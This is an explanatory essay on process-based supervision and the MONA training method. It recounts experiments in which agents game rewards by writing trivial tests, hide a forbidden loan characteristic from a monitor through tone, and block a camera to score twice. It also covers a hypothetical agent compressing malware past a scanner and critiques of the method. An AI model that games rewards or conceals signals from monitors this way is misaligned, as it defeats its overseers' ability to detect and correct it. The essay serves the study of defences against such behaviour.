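People already trust a lot of work because of how others did it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although no telescope like it had flown before. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for trials, discard those with a high risk of bias or the wrong kind of patient, and summarise the rest. To train an AI this way, developers would break a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves, then have people demonstrate or rate each one.

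Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for rewarding steps by their expected usefulness. First, outcomes are hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, so outcome-based training mostly improves AI at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Second, training that never uses outcome measures doesn't reward a system for gaming them. To train an AI that advises on business decisions, they would have it imitate choices that look good to a supervisor before the results are known, and they would give the supervisor AI tools for examining those choices.

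Ought accepted that outcome-based training is hard to resist, because a developer can almost always improve a single metric by training all the parts of a system together on it. The parts then no longer do separate jobs that people can understand. Ought hoped that a process-based system might include an evaluator that rejects such changes. In the comments on Ought's argument, a reader asked why anyone would keep that evaluator under strong pressure to improve the final metric. Another replied that a system trained only on outcomes may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which its owners would want to avoid. The cases in the earlier sections mostly support the first reader, since the usual practice is still to train an agent on one score for the whole job.

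### Step scores that still reward a bad plan

Scoring each step separately doesn't by itself remove the incentive to game the outcome. Suppose the battery company has its agent write a checklist for judging the market report, then write the report. A reviewer scores the checklist on whether each check is relevant and correct, but not on whether the checklist covers everything important. The report's score is the share of checks it passes.

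| | Checklist score | Report score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checklist | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy checklist | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The reviewer prefers the thorough checklist, but ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy one because it adds up the scores from both steps. The easy checklist scores 0.1 lower at the first step but 0.4 higher at the second, and training credits the first step with that later gain.

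Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that stops later rewards from flowing back. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, and the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. If $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$ and $a$ is a possible action, the two kinds of training aim for policies that choose as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad & \pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)\\[4pt]
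\text{MONA:}\quad & \pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The sum in the first line contains all the rewards that come after this step. MONA replaces it with the approval $r^A$, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The other term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. In the checklist example, MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8 and trains the agent to write the thorough checklist. It then separately trains the agent to write a report that passes.

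The change to the training software is small. Developers record the agent's attempts as usual, then cut each one into single-step episodes, so a report that took 200 turns becomes 200 episodes. They add the approval to each episode and run an ordinary policy-gradient update.

An agent trained this way can still take steps whose benefits come much later, such as saving its sources so that someone can check them. It learns to take these steps because the overseer expects them to be useful and rewards them. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah contrast this "foresight-via-reward" with the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary training, which can find plans that nobody would have predicted or understood.

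### Multi-step reward hacking and control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues split reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, an agent takes one undesired action that receives a high reward. In *multi-step* reward hacking, it gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were necessary together but insufficient alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. The easy checklist fits the second definition if the report that follows is weak, because the checklist alone scores less than a thorough one and the weak report would fail a thorough checklist.

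They regard the multi-step kind as more dangerous. An agent that takes several steps can use early ones to undermine the evaluation of later ones, and it can reach situations that people have never seen and so can't judge well. Developers can also limit the harm each step could do by making it small.

The theorem uses a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the things it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In the diagram, this happens when a path runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, every later situation and reward lies on such a path. Under MONA, the paths stop at the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent gains nothing at this step by setting up a high reward for a later step.

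An agent still has an incentive to influence the approval by making the overseer think an action will turn out well. The theorem also describes only what the training objective rewards, and a trained model may have picked up other aims. Finally, the theorem doesn't rule out an agent reaching a reward hack by accident, when each step towards it happens to look good to the overseer.

An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. If the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well things would go if an expert took over after each step, the agent always picks the action that gives the expert the best prospects. That action is at least as good as the expert's own choice, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores at least as well as the expert from any starting point. If the approval instead came from the policy with the highest possible score, MONA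 would match that score. But when the score is flawed, that policy exploits the flaw, so MONA would reproduce the reward hack. MONA's protection against reward hacking comes from an overseer who approves only of plans that make sense to them.

### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment resembles the checklist example. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second, fixed copy of the model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

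The experiment compared ten runs of ordinary training with ten runs of MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the code also affected how the agent wrote tests.

After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. On a problem that asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters and so lowers the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

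The ordinary agent received higher rewards than the MONA agent but did much worse on separate, high-quality tests. As in the studies of hurried raters and rubric judges, a developer who looked only at the training score would have chosen the worse agent.

MONA's rewards didn't favour varied tests either, since coverage didn't affect the score. The variety probably came from habits the model had before training, which MONA's rewards didn't discourage. If a model tended to write easy tests before training, MONA might not change that habit either, unless the overseer rated those tests lower.

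### Loan decisions and a camera

In the second experiment, the same model assessed made-up loan applications. It first wrote a summary of each application, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. The data contained a personal characteristic that the model was supposed to ignore but that always predicted the "right" decision. The applicant's income and expenses predicted that decision 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at the characteristic.

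A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs, MONA agents came close to 0.4. Ordinary agents exceeded it, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agents had learned to pass on the forbidden information through tone, describing similar finances in warmer or more doubtful terms. When the researchers changed only the characteristic in an application, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

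The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden signal that a monitor misses. It is weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning the characteristic, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it.

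The third experiment used a four-by-four grid to study longer sequences. The agent has up to 50 moves, earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one of the two boxes, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The second reward equals the penalty for 100 moves, so this strategy always earns more than pushing in one box.

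Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a policy that pushes in one box, as intended, would do from each position. They then varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count. The agent did the task properly with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, but became more likely to block the camera with longer horizons. MONA also stopped an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training from doing so, which shows that the method does more than keep agents from discovering a reward hack.

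### Noisy approval, and approval that looks at results

Real overseers make worse forecasts than this calculation, so the researchers added random errors to the approval. The agent then failed the task more often at a horizon of one step. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, and even with large errors, the agent did well in at least one setting without blocking the camera. Very noisy approval was worse at preventing reward hacking than no approval, but without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task.

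These errors were not biased towards blocking the camera. An overseer who mistook that move for good preparation would train the agent to make it. Choosing the horizon is also easier when the experimenters know the reward hack in advance, as they do in this grid. Longer horizons were safe in a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a reward hack needs has to choose the horizon cautiously.

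A limited horizon ignores distant rewards, while a discount factor only shrinks them. But looking further ahead can lower the score. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

Basing approval on results undoes much of the protection. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey the characteristic through tone again, because this swayed the fixed copy. Its training was still limited to one step, but the approval now reflected what worked later.

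Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, starting with the one they consider safest. For the market report, they would look roughly like this:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the report personally and approves steps that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes that prediction.
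4. The overseer actually finishes the report, in a simulation or for real, and the result becomes the approval.
5. The agent finishes the report in a simulation, and the result becomes the approval.
6. The agent finishes the real report, and the result becomes the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The third can already fail, because traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary, correctly bet that it would lead to a high score, and so cause the overseer to approve it.

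The ranking conflicts with the idea of rating advice after its consequences are known, and Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan result as an example of how such ratings can fail. But the loan result depended on a flawed measure that gave full marks for decisions that used the forbidden characteristic, whereas a customer who learns that a television isn't 8K gets accurate information about something they care about. Unlike MONA, rating in hindsight protects against an agent that misleads people about the future. However, it may reward an agent that arranges for the measured result to look good, which MONA protects against. The safer method therefore depends on whether the overseer's forecasts or the measured results are easier to corrupt.

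### What an agent gives up, and what it can still get away with

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, such as a chatbot flattering its user in a single reply. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, which takes only one step once the tests exist. A penalty for long programs, which was separate from MONA, kept this from increasing the agent's reward. Overseers can also make such problems worse by asking the agent to explain each action before they approve it, since the agent can then earn approval with a persuasive explanation.

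MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a surprising move that wins is a good one. But when a market report gets a surprisingly high rating, the agent may have found either a better method or a weakness in the rater.

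For these reasons, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Those systems did limited harm, and developers could still notice most bad behaviour and correct the reward. They advised more monitoring first, but would consider MONA earlier where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. For example, an agent that earns money online might start sending malicious software that a scanner would catch. If developers then penalised the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of that trick.

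In the discussion of their blog post, one of the researchers said that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. That claim has become harder to defend since Anthropic's study of cheating on its own coding tasks and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But more reward hacking doesn't by itself make MONA the best response. How much MONA reduces performance depends on how well overseers can judge single steps, and critics expect overseers to judge them badly.

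### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined nearly the same idea in 2023 in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. He got the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mostly to Paul Christiano. In this version, the AI thinks in a closed environment, perhaps for hours, then outputs a proposed action. People audit a random sample of the proposals and train the AI on their judgments. Training never adjusts the AI's earlier thinking based on what happens after it acts on the world. When Byrnes later asked whether MONA was the same idea, one of the DeepMind researchers confirmed it.

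Byrnes agrees that the proposal solves a limited problem. Ordinary training might reinforce an AI for gaining money or influence because that happened to help with a task, and the proposal prevents this. The AI will still learn to manipulate its auditors into giving high marks, but he accepts Karnofsky's view that this is much less dangerous than learning to escape control.

His first objection is that the AI may come to care about the long term anyway. Auditors approve of actions that they expect to work, so an AI that predicts audits well will also have learned to predict consequences. Wanting certain consequences would then usually help it pass the next audit, and whenever it did, training would reinforce the desire. Training would discourage the AI from giving up approval now for a later benefit. But a capable AI might one day see a chance to propose the first step of an irreversible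 plan, and a penalty after that step would come too late.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah largely concede that an agent might reason about its own goals and pick a single action that commits its later selves to them. They don't think this is bound to happen and note that the reward gives no incentive for it. Byrnes's argument also depends on the desire being useful in training, and an agent that simply predicts what auditors like would do just as well. Karnofsky suggested that such unintended goals may be a smaller problem under process-based than outcome-based supervision. Byrnes thought that possible, but he wants a plan that gives a strong reason to expect safety, and he expects one to come from changing a model's motives directly.

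His second objection is that the AI would be bad at its job. An AI that optimises only for the next audit isn't optimising for its project's success, so progress depends entirely on the auditor's judgement. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The auditor can easily check that this is reasonable, but also has to recognise it as the one useful proposal among perhaps a million that look similar, which may require redoing much of the project. Byrnes expects the problem to be worst for actions that gather information, because their value depends on hunches the AI built up along the way.

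Suppose the agent writing the battery report has read forty sources and suspects that one database counts Italian sales twice. Checking would take an hour, which subtracts 0.05 on a scale where a correct report is worth 1. Given what the agent has read, there is a 20% chance that the check will prevent an incorrect report, so its expected value is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. An overseer who hasn't read the sources puts the chance at 2% and forecasts a value of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so MONA trains the agent to skip the check.

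Ordinary training would reinforce the check if the final grade reflected whether the sales figures were right. But a rater with half an hour would probably not notice that the database had counted sales twice, so the check would take an hour without raising the grade. MONA's disadvantage is therefore largest where final grades are reliable, and developers need it less there. Byrnes compares process-based supervision with the most capable AI that a rival team could build. This is a fair test of whether firms would adopt it, but a harder one than a comparison with an agent trained on misleading grades.

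The experiments partly answer Byrnes. In both language-model tasks, the agent's true performance improved under MONA, even though its overseer was a simple scorer with narrow criteria. But both tasks had only two steps and needed almost no accumulated context. Byrnes thought this kind of training might not make the AI of 2023 less capable, and might even help it, but would severely limit AI that could figure things out for itself, so small tasks can't refute him. He also tied his argument to a particular kind of future AI and worried that he had missed good answers to his complaints.

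### Carrying the method over to long tasks

A reader of the blog post asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, and whether the agent would learn actions that impress its overseer but achieve nothing. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior researcher, replied that an overseer might carelessly approve of clicking "Menu" on a restaurant's website when the task was to book a table. But the overseer sees the history and would next approve of going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, and treating perhaps 100 clicks or keystrokes as one step. He took no position on whether such an agent would perform as well as one trained on outcomes.

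Another commenter proposed having AI systems debate in front of a human judge about which of two next steps is better. The judge would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even a correct one. The commenter also argued that it is easier to fool a person about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step. That seems right for errors visible within a step, such as a misused quotation, but it is less clear for a step whose value depends on the previous hundred.

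The size of a step greatly affects how much time the overseer spends. If an overseer spends one minute on each turn of the battery report, 200 turns take more than three hours. Dividing the report into ten stages and spending three minutes on each takes half an hour, the same as a single rating of the finished report. But the agent then has twenty turns within each stage to make that stage look good, and MONA does nothing to prevent this.

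Developers would therefore want a model to supply most of the approvals. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid with the camera. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the reward hack, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. The table compares his best run with the original researchers' released results for a neural network, which he analysed without retraining the network.

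| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed the task nearly nine times in ten, and if it can't push one box into the hole, it is unlikely to push in two. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. He points out that longer training could either improve the agent's work or bring back reward hacking.

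The DeepMind researchers wanted to try more realistic tasks, but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. One of them thought this had probably become easier by the time of the post, though the main team had moved on to other work. Developers now train agents over hundreds of turns, and some methods already score each step by the progress it makes. Those methods still add the step scores together, so turning one of them into MONA would mean using each score to reward only its own step.

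Under MONA, an overseer who catches the wrong sales figure at step 40 of the battery report can penalise that step alone. If the overseer misses the mistake and the forecast later turns out to be wrong, the reward for step 40 won't change, because MONA keeps later results out of training. The developer would have to use the discovery to teach the overseer what to look for next time.
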